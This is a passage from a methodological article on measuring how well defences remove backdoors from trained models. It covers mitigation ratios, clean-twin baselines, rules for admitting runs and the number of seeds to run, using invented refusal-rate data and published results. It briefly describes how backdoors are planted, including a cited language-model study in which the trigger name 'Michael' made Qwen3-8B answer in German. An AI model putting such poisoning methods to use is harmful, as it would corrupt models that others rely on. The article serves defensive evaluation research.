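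SE(M) ≈ √[ (1 − M)² SE(P)² + SE(D)² + M² SE(C)² ] / (P − C)

The whole error is divided by P − C, so halving the gap doubles the error if everything else stays the same. When M is close to 1, errors in P hardly matter, because they change the numerator and the denominator by nearly the same proportion. Most of the uncertainty then comes from the defended rate and the floor. For the invented data, with 200 prompts per model, the formula gives these standard errors:

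| Invented data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P − C, in points | 56 | 40 | 2 | 66 | 33 |
| Mitigation | 85.7% | 95.0% | 200% | 77.3% | 90.9% |
| Standard error, in points | 5.2 | 7.0 | 221 | 4.8 | 7.7 |

The 221 is unreliable because the approximation is poor when the denominator is close to zero. Franz's rule of thumb is to use the formula only when the denominator is at least three standard errors from zero. Fieller's interval does not have this limitation. Still, the table shows roughly how little information seed 3 adds. Its percentage is about thirty times less precise than any of the others, yet it gets a fifth of the weight in the average.

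Changing the number of prompts that seed 3's twin refused, and nothing else, shows how sensitive the result is.

| Refusals by seed 3's twin, of 200 (invented data) | Seed 3's mitigation | Mean of the five percentages | Percentage from the mean rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 160% | 101.8% | 86.6% |
| 14 (as measured) | 200% | 109.8% | 86.8% |
| 15 | 267% | 123.1% | 87.0% |
| 16 | 400% | 149.8% | 87.2% |
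| 17 | 800% | 229.8% | 87.5% |
| 18 | undefined | undefined | 87.7% |
| 19 | −800% | −90.2% | 87.9% |

Five more refusals out of 200 change the average mitigation from 109.8% to −90.2%, while the percentage computed from the mean rates moves by about one point.

Relative reduction is more stable because its denominator in seed 3 is 9 points. For that seed, the relative reduction is 44.4%, with a standard error of about 21 points. It would become just as unstable if P were close to zero.

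### Two ways to average

The mean of ratios is the average of the percentages computed for each seed, here 109.8%. The ratio of means is a single percentage computed from the averaged rates, here 86.8%. If the victim in seed 3 had refused 15% of the prompts instead of 9%, the mean of ratios would fall 15 points to 94.8%, while the ratio of means would rise only slightly, to 87.2%.

The ratio of means is also an average of the five percentages, but it weights each seed's percentage by that seed's gap between P and C. Seed 4 has a weight of 66/197, or 34%, and seed 3 has a weight of 2/197, or 1%. In the mean of ratios, every seed has a weight of 20%.

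The ratio of means estimates the share of the total backdoor effect that the defence removes across all installations. The mean of ratios is meant to estimate the average share removed per installation, counting strong and weak backdoors equally. The two can differ even if every rate is measured perfectly. In seeds 1, 2, 4 and 5, the mean of ratios is 87.2%, and the ratio of means is lower, at 85.6%, because seed 4 has the strongest backdoor and the lowest mitigation. Someone who wants to know how a defence performs on a typical victim may reasonably prefer the mean of ratios, but it is usable only if every seed has a gap well above its measurement error.

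The mean of ratios can be systematically wrong. Suppose the true gap between P and C is 4 points and the defence lowers the ASR by 4 points, so the true mitigation is 100%. If measurement error makes the gap look like 2 points half the time and 6 points the other half, the two percentages are 200% and 67%. Their average is 133%, because underestimating the gap raises the percentage by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Repeating the experiment a thousand times would bring the average closer to 133%, whereas averaging the gaps before dividing would bring the result closer to 100%.

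Ogliore, Huss and Nagashima (2011), in *Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis*, worked this out for a method of measuring isotopes in rock and other samples. Instruments count atoms of two isotopes over many short cycles, and analysts traditionally averaged the ratios from each cycle. If the counts are independent and the denominator averages 10 per cycle, that average is about 12% too high however many cycles there are. Adding the counts over 100 cycles before dividing cuts the error to about 0.1%. According to Ogliore and colleagues, many people believed the two methods gave the same answer.

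These exact figures do not apply to backdoor experiments. P appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so their errors are correlated, which usually reduces the bias and can reverse it. A gap between two refusal rates can also be negative, unlike a count of atoms. Franz simulated normally distributed data and found that the mean of ratios was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, depending on how variable the denominator was. The mean of ratios also varied far more between simulations than the ratio of means.

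The ratio of means is also somewhat biased, but the bias shrinks as the number of seeds grows. Ogliore and colleagues recommend correcting the remaining bias with Beale's estimator when it matters. In the invented data, this changes the 86.8% to 86.0%. Franz reports that such corrections seem to make little difference in practice, and with five seeds a change of 0.8 points is much smaller than the other uncertainties.

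The median of the five percentages, 90.9%, is another way to describe a typical installation. It would be the same whether seed 3 came out at 200% or 800%, but would drop to 85.7% if seed 3 were −800%. Dunnett and colleagues use medians in their tests of pruning because some of their results have long tails. But the median can hide failures, since a defence that did nothing in two of five seeds could still have a high median.

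### Capping, dropping and reporting points

Capping a value of 200% at 100% hides a run in which the backdoor barely worked. People often do this on the grounds that no defence can remove more than the whole backdoor. In the invented data, the cap lowers the mean of ratios from 109.8% to 89.8%, which looks much more believable, and the standard deviation of the five percentages from 50.9 to 8.7 points. A reader would see five consistent results, and seed 3 would count as the defence's only complete success even though it has by far the weakest evidence.

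Capping scores at 100% also biases the average, because it removes errors in only one direction. If a perfect defence scores 96% in one run and 104% in another, the average is correct at 100%, but capping lowers it to 98%. A cap would also hide cases where D really is below C, including those where the defence suppressed ordinary behaviour or broke the model.

Some established scores have a built-in cap, such as the DER, which *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses to compare defences. The DER ignores rises in accuracy, but such rises are not always rare. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), a model with a WaNet backdoor had a clean accuracy of 91.25%. Fine-tuning, two kinds of pruning and Neural Cleanse all raised it, with fine-tuning reaching 93.48%. The DER for fine-tuning was 86.32%, the same as if accuracy had not changed.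 Without the cap, it would have been 87.4%. The effect is small here, but the cap hides the difference between defences that improve accuracy and defences that leave it unchanged.

Franz found that trimming, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging, made the mean of ratios much less variable but left the bias in place.

Dropping seed 3 gives a mean of ratios of 87.2%, close to the ratio of means, but the result then describes only the installations where the backdoor took hold, not all of them. That may well be the better measure, provided the experimenter sets the rule for excluding weak attacks before seeing the defence's results. Dropping a seed because its percentage looks strange is harder to defend, because an experimenter who removes a 200% but keeps a lucky 98% is selecting results by their outcome.

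Reporting percentage points avoids the division. The mean drop in the invented data is 34.2 points, and seed 3 has a drop of 4 points, which is small but not strange. Changing seed 3's P from 9% to 15% raises the mean drop to 35.4 points. The excess over the floor, D minus C, also needs no division. It averages 5.2 points, and in seed 3 it is −2 points, which most readers would rightly take for noise.

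Percentage-point drops make it hard to compare a defence's effect on strong and weak attacks. In Yang and colleagues' Verilog experiments, the defence cut the average ASR from 45.51% to 1.50% when 1% of the training data was poisoned, and from 97.01% to 4.70% when 10% was poisoned. The drops are 44 and 92 points, which makes the defence look twice as good against the heavier poisoning. But it removed nearly the same share of the ASR in both cases, 96.7% and 95.2%.

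In the invented data, points and percentages rank the seeds differently. Seed 4 has the largest drop, 51 points, but the lowest mitigation, 77.3%, because its defended model still refuses 15 points more often than the twin. Seed 5 drops only 30 points, but its mitigation is 90.9% because the defended model ends 3 points above the floor. The percentages are more informative than the drops for comparing how completely the defence worked on these two victims. Both had backdoors strong enough to support the division, with gaps of 66 and 33 points, unlike seed 3, whose gap was 2 points.

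## Choosing the reference models and the runs to admit

The usual way to judge a defence is to compare the defended model with the same poisoned model before the defence. The difference includes both the removal of the backdoor and any effect the defence has on all models, poisoned or not. It also depends on how good the poisoned model was to begin with.

Running the same defence on the clean twin helps separate these effects. The twin has no backdoor to remove, so any change in it comes from the defence. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting how a model that nobody has attacked behaves under the defence. Xu and colleagues checked six papers that introduced widely used defences, the DER score and BackdoorBench, and none reported how much a defence degrades a clean model.

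TARE, a preprint from October 2026, mainly measures how much clean accuracy a model loses when a defence is applied, rather than how much its ASR falls, but much of the reasoning also applies to mitigation scores.

### Four models instead of two

Each installation gives four clean accuracies:

| | Before the defence | After the defence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | V | V′ | Reported cost = V − V′ |
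| Clean twin | T | T′ | Tare = T − T′ |

The two rows can be compared in two ways:

interaction = (V − V′) − (T − T′)

paired contrast = T′ − V′

The interaction, which is the reported cost minus the tare, measures how much more accuracy the victim lost to the defence than the twin did. The paired contrast is the defended twin's accuracy minus the defended victim's. It equals the interaction plus T − V, the accuracy the victim had already lost to the poisoning.

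Xu and colleagues ran eight defences on models backdoored with BadNets and on their twins, using CIFAR-10 and eleven seeds. The table gives the results for five of the defences in percentage points. A negative accuracy loss means that accuracy rose.

| Defence | Reported cost | Tare | Interaction | Paired contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 2.94 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 | 3.83 |
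| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 | 0.80 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 | 0.76 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 | 0.21 |

Fine-pruning (pruning followed by fine-tuning) slightly improves the victim's accuracy but lowers a clean model's by about a point, so measuring the victim alone would hide the loss. SAU lowers the twin's accuracy by almost twice as much as the victim's, partly because the twin starts 2.06 points higher.

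If someone runs SAU as a precaution on a model with a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, the expected drop in accuracy is 10% of 1.39 plus 90% of 2.70, or 2.57 points. The published figure of 1.39 applies only to a model that is certainly poisoned.

The difference can be much larger for a defence that acts during training. ABL selects the examples that a network learns fastest, which are often the poisoned ones, and makes the network unlearn them. On clean data, the network unlearns clean examples. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that ABL lowered accuracy by about 4 points on BadNets data and 21 points on clean data. In the TARE experiments, it lowered the accuracy of the BadNets twins by 33 points.

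Neither the interaction nor the paired contrast measures the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. Xu and colleagues showed this with clean models whose accuracy they had deliberately lowered, either by mislabelling some training images or by training on fewer. These models had no backdoor, so the true loss from removal was zero. Extrapolated to the 2.06-point gap in the BadNets experiment, the wrong labels would produce an interaction of −1.14 points and the smaller training set one of +0.41. A lower starting accuracy can therefore push the interaction in either direction, and the preprint gives both quantities without correcting the reported loss.

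The defence should run with the same settings on both models, including the amount of clean data it may use. Fine-pruning lowered the scores of never-poisoned models by 3.79 points when it could use 1% of the training data, and by 0.28 points when it could use all of it.

An experimenter who does not know which examples are poisoned cannot build an exact twin, but can use another clean model trained by the same recipe. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, this substitution changed a single measurement by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average. For the other four defences, the average error was 1.6 to 6.8 points, so one substitute model would not be enough.

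### A learning-rate schedule that never decays

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's weights. Most training runs lower it towards the end, which lets the weights settle and usually improves accuracy. BackdoorBench does this by default over 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

BackdoorBench never lowers the learning rate for three of its sixteen attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware). Their schedule first cuts the rate at epoch 100, when training is already over. The original code for these attacks ran for 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench shortened the runs without moving the cuts. The resulting victim models are under-trained, so fine-tuning them as a defence also completes their training and raises their accuracy, whether or not they have a backdoor.

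Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changing nothing else. They ran each of the four combinations with eleven seeds. The table shows the tare in points, averaged over fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before the defence | Tare |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never falls (as supplied) | 91.50% | −1.84 (−2.18 to −1.50) |
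| WaNet | Falls (swapped) | 94.18% | +0.78 (0.70 to 0.87) |
| BadNets | Falls (as supplied) | 93.71% | +0.50 (0.42 to 0.59) |
| BadNets | Never falls (swapped) | 91.09% | −2.08 (−2.40 to −1.76) |

In all 44 seeds, the sign of the tare depended on the schedule, not the attack. The average accuracies of the four groups of twins spanned about 3 points before the defence and at most 0.66 points after any one of the three defences. These defences bring a model to roughly the same accuracy wherever it starts, so the accuracy it appears to lose depends mostly on its starting accuracy.

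The DER score hides this effect because it counts any rise in accuracy as zero. When Xu and colleagues calculated DER from BackdoorBench's public results for five defences, it set an accuracy gain to zero in 13 of the 15 combinations with an under-trained victim model and in none of the 25 with a fully trained one.

They then read 48 papers that cite BackdoorBench and propose a defence. Two of these papers claim that their defence does not reduce accuracy, and the claim depends on the under-trained victims. In one, Lin and colleagues report that average clean accuracy rose from 91.34% to 91.70% after their defence, TSBD. Without the two affected attacks, the average is lower after the defence than before. The other paper, which proposes CGD, reports a gain of 3.4% for WaNet.

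When Xu and colleagues ran the released code of both methods on WaNet twins, TSBD raised accuracy by 1.11 points and CGD by 2.43 points, although there was no backdoor to remove. With a decaying learning rate, TSBD lowered the twins' accuracy by 2.59 points and CGD by 0.41. The affected claims take up only a sentence or so in each paper, and neither paper's evidence that its method removes backdoors depends on them.

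The schedule experiment is convincing because changing one setting reverses the result in both directions. A smaller test in a second toolkit, BackdoorBox, gave a similar result for fine-tuning and NAD. But nearly all the evidence comes from small photographs and from BackdoorBench. The work is a preprint, and one person classified the 48 papers.

The researchers wrote down their predictions before the new runs but kept the dated files themselves instead of placing them in a public registry, so outsiders have less assurance about the timing. Several predictions failed. With 1% of the training data poisoned, most victims did not acquire a working backdoor, and all four predictions for that experiment counted as failures. The researchers also predicted that heavier BadNets poisoning would raise the reported cost, but the cost fell for all eight defences.

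The tare also doesn't change how defences rank against a single attack, because they all start from the same victim and a low starting point helps them equally. The tare matters for claims that a defence causes no loss of performance, and for averages or comparisons across attacks.

### What carries over to mitigation scores

The training schedule affected the ASR as well as the accuracy. With a falling learning rate, WaNet produced a working backdoor in all 11 seeds, compared with 8 of 11 before. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD reduced the ASR of BadNets to 5% or less in all 33 runs when the learning rate fell, but in only 15 of 33 when it did not. Xu and colleagues present that last comparison as descriptive, not as a planned test, but it suggests that a setting in the attack can determine whether a defence appears to work. Mitigation percentages from differently trained victims are therefore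 not directly comparable.

A defended twin can also show whether a defence suppresses the target behaviour in general. Suppose that in the invented data the defence lowers the twins' average refusal rate from 6.4% to 3.4%. Writing C′ for this new rate, one could subtract the twins' drop from the victims' drop:

[(P − D) − (C − C′)] / (P − C) = 1 − (D − C′) / (P − C)

Comparing the defended victim with a twin that has had the same treatment gives a mitigation of 79.2%. The floor-corrected mitigation is 86.8%.

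The subtraction assumes that general suppression lowers both models' rates by the same number of points, which may be wrong. The twins' rate fell by nearly half. If the defence nearly halved refusals of every kind, it would lower the victims' rate from 45.8% to about 24% without doing anything specific to the backdoor. TARE does not propose this score, and the four rates alone are not enough to tell whether suppression lowers both rates by the same number of points or by the same proportion. It is safer to print C′ beside P, D and C, and to keep the usual percentage.

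### Rules for admitting a run

The TARE experiments had three main admission rules. The victim's ASR had to be at least 90% before the defence, the twin's ASR could be at most 5%, and the defended model had to keep its clean accuracy within 20 points of its starting value. Other experiments need different thresholds, but the reasons for the rules apply more widely.

**Requiring a minimum ASR before the defence** keeps out runs like seed 3 of the invented data, in which the backdoor hardly took hold. The three failed WaNet victims had ASRs of 37%, 64% and 75%, compared with 94% to 99% for the other eight. The failed victims had normal clean accuracy, so only a test with the trigger revealed the failure. At that rate, a single run of the attack would have had a better than one in four chance of producing a failed victim.

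A minimum of 90% would reject every seed in the invented data, where the strongest backdoor reaches 71%. A minimum gap between P and C makes more sense when the floor is well above zero. Requiring a gap of at least 20 points would exclude only seed 3.

The experimenter has to choose the minimum before running the defence, because the choice can change the result:

| Minimum P (invented data) | Seeds admitted | Ratio of means | Mean of ratios |
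|---|---|---|---|
| None | All five | 86.8% | 109.8% |
| 30% | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| 40% | 1, 2, 4 | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| 50% | 1, 4 | 81.1% | 81.5% |
| 70% | 4 | 77.3% | 77.3% |

Each of these minimums seems reasonable, so someone who saw the table before choosing could pick the one that supported their preferred conclusion, even without meaning to.

A smaller bias arises if the same test decides which victims to admit and supplies P. Victims near the threshold are more likely to pass when chance inflates their measured ASR, and an inflated P usually raises the mitigation percentage if it is below 100%. Using one set of prompts for admission and another for the score avoids this bias.

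The twin should have a maximum ASR, because a contaminated twin raises the floor and makes the defence look better. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, leaving ten poisoned images among 50,000 had almost no effect on the twin's ASR for BadNets. For the Blended attack, it raised the twin's ASR to 13.4%, compared with 2.6% for a model that had never seen the trigger. Three images gave 5.8%, while a single image gave 2.4% and passed the test.

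The same 10.8-point increase would raise the floor in the invented data from 6.4% to 17.2%. The mitigation would then rise from 86.8% to 119.6%, even though the defence had not changed.

A fixed maximum of 5% works for attacks on image classifiers, because a clean classifier should rarely choose the attacker's class. The same limit would exclude four of the five invented twins, which refuse some prompts for ordinary reasons. If the twin's training data contains no poison, a high floor comes from the behaviour itself and is no reason to reject the twin. If some poison remains, the comparison should use a model that never saw the trigger.

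A **utility floor** catches defences that lower the ASR by ruining the model. An early version of one pruning defence in the TARE experiments left some models with 10% accuracy on ten classes, no better than guessing, and the ASR test counted them as successes. In the later experiments, the floor caught 48 such runs for the defence RNP and 14 for ABL.

The 20-point allowance is generous, since the classifier that lost 19 points of accuracy to ABL in the earlier DER example would still pass. Someone planning to use the repaired model would probably want a stricter limit.

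Unlike the other two rules, the utility floor depends on what the defence did, so a run that falls below it should count as a failure of the defence. If the experimenter drops such runs from the average without saying so, a defence that ruins half its models will be judged only on the other half.

### Why the defence's result must not decide admission

Suppose an experimenter keeps only the runs in which the defence "worked", meaning the ASR ended at 10% or below. Of the four invented seeds with a strong backdoor, this rule keeps seeds 2 and 5 and drops seeds 1 and 4. The ratio of means rises from 85.6% to 93.2% because the dropped runs had the lowest mitigation, so the higher score gives no new information about the defence.

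Selecting successful runs is reasonable for a different question, namely how much accuracy a model loses when a defence succeeds in removing the backdoor. To answer it, Xu and colleagues averaged only the runs with an ASR of 5% or less after the defence. In one set of their experiments, this raised the average reported accuracy loss from 2.11 to 2.51 points. They also reported how often each defence succeeded, which readers need because a defence that loses little accuracy when it works is of little use if it rarely works.

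Excluding weak attacks is easier to justify, but it has a drawback. Zhu and colleagues tested a defence that adds a small side branch to a network during training, lets the branch absorb the backdoor, and then deletes it. They used poisoning rates from 1% to 50%. For two clean-label attacks, SIG and CL, they calculated the rate as a share of the target class only. At a rate of 10%, SIG reached an ASR of 48.18% and CL 1.78%, so they left both out of the 1% test.

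The reason is sound for CL, because an attack that works less than 2% of the time leaves almost nothing to remove, and the exclusion depends on the attack's strength, not on the defence's result. It is less clearly sound for SIG, which still worked on nearly half the images at 10%. The paper gives no minimum ASR and no measured rate for either attack at 1%.

The omission may also hide harm done by the defence. For BadNets and Blended, which stayed in the test, clean accuracy was lower at a poisoning rate of 1%. Zhu and colleagues explain that a weak backdoor is harder to distinguish from easily learned ordinary features, so the side branch absorbs some of those features too. SIG and CL might have shown the same problem, which would matter to a defender who does not know whether the data is poisoned.

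The same paper handles another pair of failed attacks better. At a poisoning rate of 1%, BadNets did not work on two image models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The ASRs were 0.19% and 0.15% before the defence, and 0.13% and 0.14% after it. The relative reductions would be 32% and 7%, but these are meaningless because all four rates are close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. The results do show that the defence lowered each model's clean accuracy by only 0.16 points when there was no working backdoor. Zhu and colleagues reported these results and repeated the attack at a poisoning rate of 10%, where it succeeded about 98% of the time.

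Listing the failed runs without a mitigation percentage keeps this information without distorting the average. The number of failures should appear beside the score. For the invented data, with a minimum gap of 20 points set in advance, the result could read: "The backdoor took hold in 4 of 5 installations. Mitigation was 85.6% over those four and 86.8% over all five." An experimenter who replaces failed installations with new seeds should report the total number of attempts, because an attack that takes hold in four of five attempts is very different from one that takes hold in four of twenty.

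## Which runs to repeat, and how many

An experimenter can repeat a backdoor experiment at several levels. Asking the finished models more questions takes little compute, running the defence again takes more, and installing the backdoor again means training at least two models from the start. The repetitions that take less compute can only be used to answer narrower questions, so "five runs" means little unless the reader knows what changed between runs.

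### Where chance enters

The first random step is the choice of examples to poison. Wu and colleagues note that most studies pick them at random and that the strength of the attack often varies a lot between repeated evaluations. They don't quantify this variation, but they compared random selection with three rules that rank examples by how sure a clean model is about them. With 1% of the training data poisoned, random selection and one of the rules generally gave stronger attacks than the other two rules. With 10% poisoned, most of the four methods performed about equally well.

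The draw matters because some poisoned examples contribute much more to the attack than others. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) counted how often a network learned a poisoned example and then got it wrong later in training. About 62% of the examples had no such lapses. Removing fewer than 60% of the examples, starting with those that had the fewest lapses, made almost no difference to the attack, while removing those with many lapses weakened it considerably. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about clean-label attacks. A small random draw may contain few of the influential examples, which would explain why selection matters more at 1% than at 10%.

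Results can also vary with the classes used in the attack, which many experimenters fix. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) found that success rates depended heavily on which pair of classes the attack used, and recommends choosing the pairs at random. BackdoorBench always uses the first class as the target in its standard settings, so running more seeds would not show how well a defence works with another target.

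Training the victim adds randomness through the network's initial weights and the order of the data, and the defence adds more. ABL, for instance, sets aside 1% of the training examples for unlearning. When Wu and colleagues tested it against one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, all 500 examples it set aside were clean at a 5% poisoning rate, and all 500 were poisoned at 10%. Between these extremes, small differences in training could well decide whether the defence works.

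Many defences also need a sample of clean data. In BackdoorBench this is usually 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. A defender with only two images per class would have 20, and the result would probably depend much more on which images were chosen than it does with 2,500.

Finally, the test prompts are a sample of those the experimenter could have used. A language model's output is also usually partly random, so the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

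The table lists the claims that different repetitions support. Each row assumes new draws of everything in the rows above it as well.

| What changes between runs | What stays the same | What the results describe |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled outputs | Models and prompts | These models on these prompts |
| Test prompts | Models | These models on prompts of this kind |
| The defence's random choices and clean data | Victim | The defence on this one victim |
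| The victim's training | Poisoned data set | The defence on victims trained on this data set |
| The whole installation | Attack recipe, type of model, target | The defence against this attack recipe |

The third row is the easiest to misread. Suppose an experimenter runs the defence five times on seed 4's victim in the invented data, and the defended rate always ends between 18% and 22%. The drop is then between 49 and 53 points every time. The results vary little, but they all come from one victim, so they don't show that the drop is 30 points in seed 5 or that the backdoor hardly works in seed 3. Running the defence five times on each of five victims doesn't give 25 independent results, because runs on the same victim resemble each other. Treating them as independent would make the standard error too small.

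### Repeating the whole installation

Xu and colleagues treat the installation of the backdoor as the unit to repeat. A general claim about a defence is about what happens when all the random choices vary, so an experiment that fixes some of them will usually understate the uncertainty. They cite *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* by Bouthillier and colleagues (2021), an earlier paper on benchmarks in general, for this practice.

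Xu and colleagues report that giving the victim and its twin the same seed did not narrow their intervals. A shared seed could save some repetitions if a seed that produced a high result for one model also produced a high result for the other, because the difference between them would then vary less than either result does. But the two models turn out differently even with the same seed.

The invented data shows the same pattern. The standard deviation is 24.0 points for the poisoned baseline and 24.6 points for the gap between the baseline and the floor, so subtracting the twin's rate does not reduce the spread. Comparing a victim with its own defended version does reduce it. The drop has a standard deviation of 18.8 points, whereas it would be 24.7 if the baselines and defended rates were unrelated. They are related because the defended model is a repaired copy of the victim, and victims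 with stronger backdoors tend to have higher defended rates.

### More seeds or more prompts

Two kinds of error affect an average over seeds. Seeds differ from each other, and each seed's result is only an estimate from a limited number of prompts. With S seeds and n fresh prompts for each,

variance of the mean = σ²/S + v/(S × n)

Here σ² is the variance between seeds that would remain with unlimited prompts, and v is the variance that a single prompt contributes. For one rate p, v is p(1 − p). For the percentage-point drop, v is P(1 − P) + D(1 − D) if the errors in the two rates are independent. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

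More seeds shrink both terms, whereas more prompts shrink only the second. In the invented data, the five drops have a variance of 18.8², or about 354. The formula for v, averaged over the seeds and divided by 200 prompts, gives about 15, so prompt noise accounts for roughly 4% of the total and σ² is about 339. With the same five seeds, unlimited prompts would cut the standard error of the mean drop only from 8.4 to 8.2 points, while ten seeds with 200 prompts each would cut it to about 6.0.

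The next table divides a fixed total of 1,000 prompts among different numbers of seeds.

| Seeds × prompts per seed (invented data) | Standard error of the mean drop |
|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 18.5 points |
| 2 × 500 | 13.1 points |
| 5 × 200 | 8.4 points |
| 10 × 100 | 6.1 points |
| 20 × 50 | 4.5 points |

The design in the first row is the most misleading in practice. Someone with a single seed cannot estimate the variation between seeds and can compute a standard error only from the prompts. Here that standard error would be about 1.7 points, less than a tenth of the true uncertainty about the average drop.

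The formula assumes new prompts for every seed. If all the seeds share the same 200, an unusually easy or hard set shifts every result in the same direction, and adding seeds does not average out the shift. In the invented data, this could leave an error of as much as 3 or 4 points. A larger set of prompts reduces this error and usually takes little compute compared with training.

Prompt noise also matters more when rates vary little between seeds. The clean twins' rates have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, but testing on 200 prompts would by itself give each twin's rate a standard error of about 1.7 points. Using more prompts is therefore the obvious way to measure the floor more precisely.

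### How many seeds

The width of a confidence interval depends on how much results vary between seeds and how many seeds are run. The table gives the distance from the mean to either end of a 95% interval, first in standard deviations and then in points for the invented drop, assuming its standard deviation stays at 18.8.

| Seeds | Half-width in standard deviations | Half-width for the drop (invented data) |
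|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 169 points |
| 3 | 2.5 | 47 points |
| 5 | 1.24 | 23 points |
| 10 | 0.72 | 13 points |
| 20 | 0.47 | 9 points |

Two seeds are too few, because the confidence interval is wider than the whole range of possible drops. Adding a third narrows it by almost three quarters, and going from three to five halves it. Further seeds help less, and doubling from ten to twenty narrows the interval by only about a third.

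Five seeds is therefore a reasonable minimum for putting an interval on the result, but whether it is enough depends on the spread and on the claim. Estimating the drop in the invented example to within 10 points either way would take about 17 seeds. Such plans are rough because five seeds give a poor estimate of the spread. The true standard deviation in the example could plausibly be anywhere between 11 and 54 points.

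The number of seeds needed also depends on the defence. Xu and colleagues used eleven seeds to measure how much accuracy BadNets twins lost to fine-tuning and to I-BAU. The margin of error was 0.07 points for fine-tuning and 1.71 points for I-BAU, which implies standard deviations of about 0.1 and 2.5 points. Three seeds would therefore be enough to measure fine-tuning's effect to within about a quarter of a point, but I-BAU would need about a hundred seeds to get within half a point.

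Fewer seeds can be enough when the effect is large. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the chat model Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers. Some of the lists, though they contained no German, came from a copy of the model instructed to answer only in German, and the prompts for those lists contained the name "Michael". When 30% of the 30,000 training examples were of this kind, the fine-tuned model answered 58.7% of test prompts containing "Michael" in German, compared with 0% when none or all of the examples were.

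Each of these rates is a mean over three runs, which the plot also shows as separate points. These results are good evidence that a mixture has an effect that neither pure data set has, but much weaker evidence that 30% is the best proportion, because Clarke and colleagues found that the peak's height and location both varied when they repeated the experiment.

### Results that fall into two groups

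An average can also mislead when results from different seeds fall into two distinct groups. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, tested methods for finding poisoned images in training data. One of them, activation clustering, splits each class's images into two groups according to the network's internal activity. Tamang's version flags the smaller group as poisoned if it makes up no more than 35% of the class.

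As a control, Tamang ran the method on clean data with five seeds. On chest X-rays, it flagged none of the 4,708 images under any seed. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 1,731 of the 50,000 images (3.46%) under one seed, 1,499 (3.00%) under another, and none under the other three. These counts are too large to be a few borderline cases. Tamang does not know why this happened, but suggests that some networks may group similar-looking images together for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

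On CIFAR-10, the method raised about 3% false alarms with two of the five seeds and none with the other three. This summary is better than the mean of 1.3%, which is not close to the rate for any seed, or the usual 95% interval, which would run from −0.9% to 3.5% and include impossible negative rates. The main unknown is then the share of seeds that produce false alarms. Five seeds are too few to estimate it well, since two out of five is compatible with a true share anywhere from 5% to 85%.

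Neural Cleanse, which repairs a model only if it finds signs of a trigger, produces the same pattern in mitigation. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, found that the search for a trigger was very unstable over five seeds. The ASR fell sharply when the search succeeded and stayed high when it failed. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, Neural Cleanse brought the ASR of BadNets victims to 5% or below in 8 of 11 seeds.

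The defence also gave false alarms on 5 of the 11 clean twins. Those five lost 2.71 points of accuracy on average, and the other six lost nothing because the defence did not modify them. The mean over all eleven, about 1.2 points, is the right figure for the expected loss over many models, but the owner of a single model will most likely see either no loss or a loss more than twice as large.

Small experiments can miss one of the groups. If 40% of seeds give false alarms, a single run has a 60% chance of showing none, and three runs have a 22% chance. If a defence fails in one installation out of ten, 29 installations are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Printing every seed's result takes a line or two in a table and shows readers the groups, which a mean and standard deviation would hide.

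### When a run is too expensive to repeat

Repeating runs on small image models takes fairly little compute. Xu and colleagues logged 118 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for a table of seven attacks and eight defences, and at least 328 for all their BackdoorBench experiments. They used eleven seeds for BadNets and WaNet, the two attacks in their main experiment, eight for Blended and five for each of the other four. Using more seeds for the comparison that supports the main claim is sensible, since spreading the runs evenly would have made that comparison less precise.

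The 2022 version of BackdoorBench had too many combinations to repeat every run. Wu and colleagues ran all 8,000 pairs of attack and defence with seed 0, so that others could reproduce the numbers exactly, and repeated a subset with five seeds. Results in the subset mostly varied little between seeds, except for Neural Cleanse and, at low poisoning rates, ABL. The later BackdoorBench paper, however, describes large fluctuation. One possible explanation is that the five runs used the same poisoned examples, since the supplement describes them as a test of how initial weights and the methods' own randomness affect results.

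Repeating a subset is a good compromise if it includes weak attacks and unstable defences, where the spread is likely to be largest. The remaining single-seed results can still show broad patterns across many attacks, but small differences between two of them mean little. When Xu and colleagues corrected the training schedule for WaNet, 3 of the 28 pairs of defences swapped order in the DER ranking. They could not reliably distinguish the defences in any of those three pairs when they compared results seed by seed on the original victim models.

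Comparing defences on the same victims saves a lot of training. The difference between two drops is then the difference between the two defended rates, because the poisoned baseline cancels out. Suppose two defences both have the spread of the invented data, and their defended rates vary independently. With five shared victims, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±10 points. If each defence had its own five victims, it would be about ±27 points, despite twice as much training.

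When training is expensive and the defence is cheap, it can also make sense to run the defence several times on each victim. With k runs on each of S victims,

variance of the mean = (σ²ᵥ + σ²_d/k) / S

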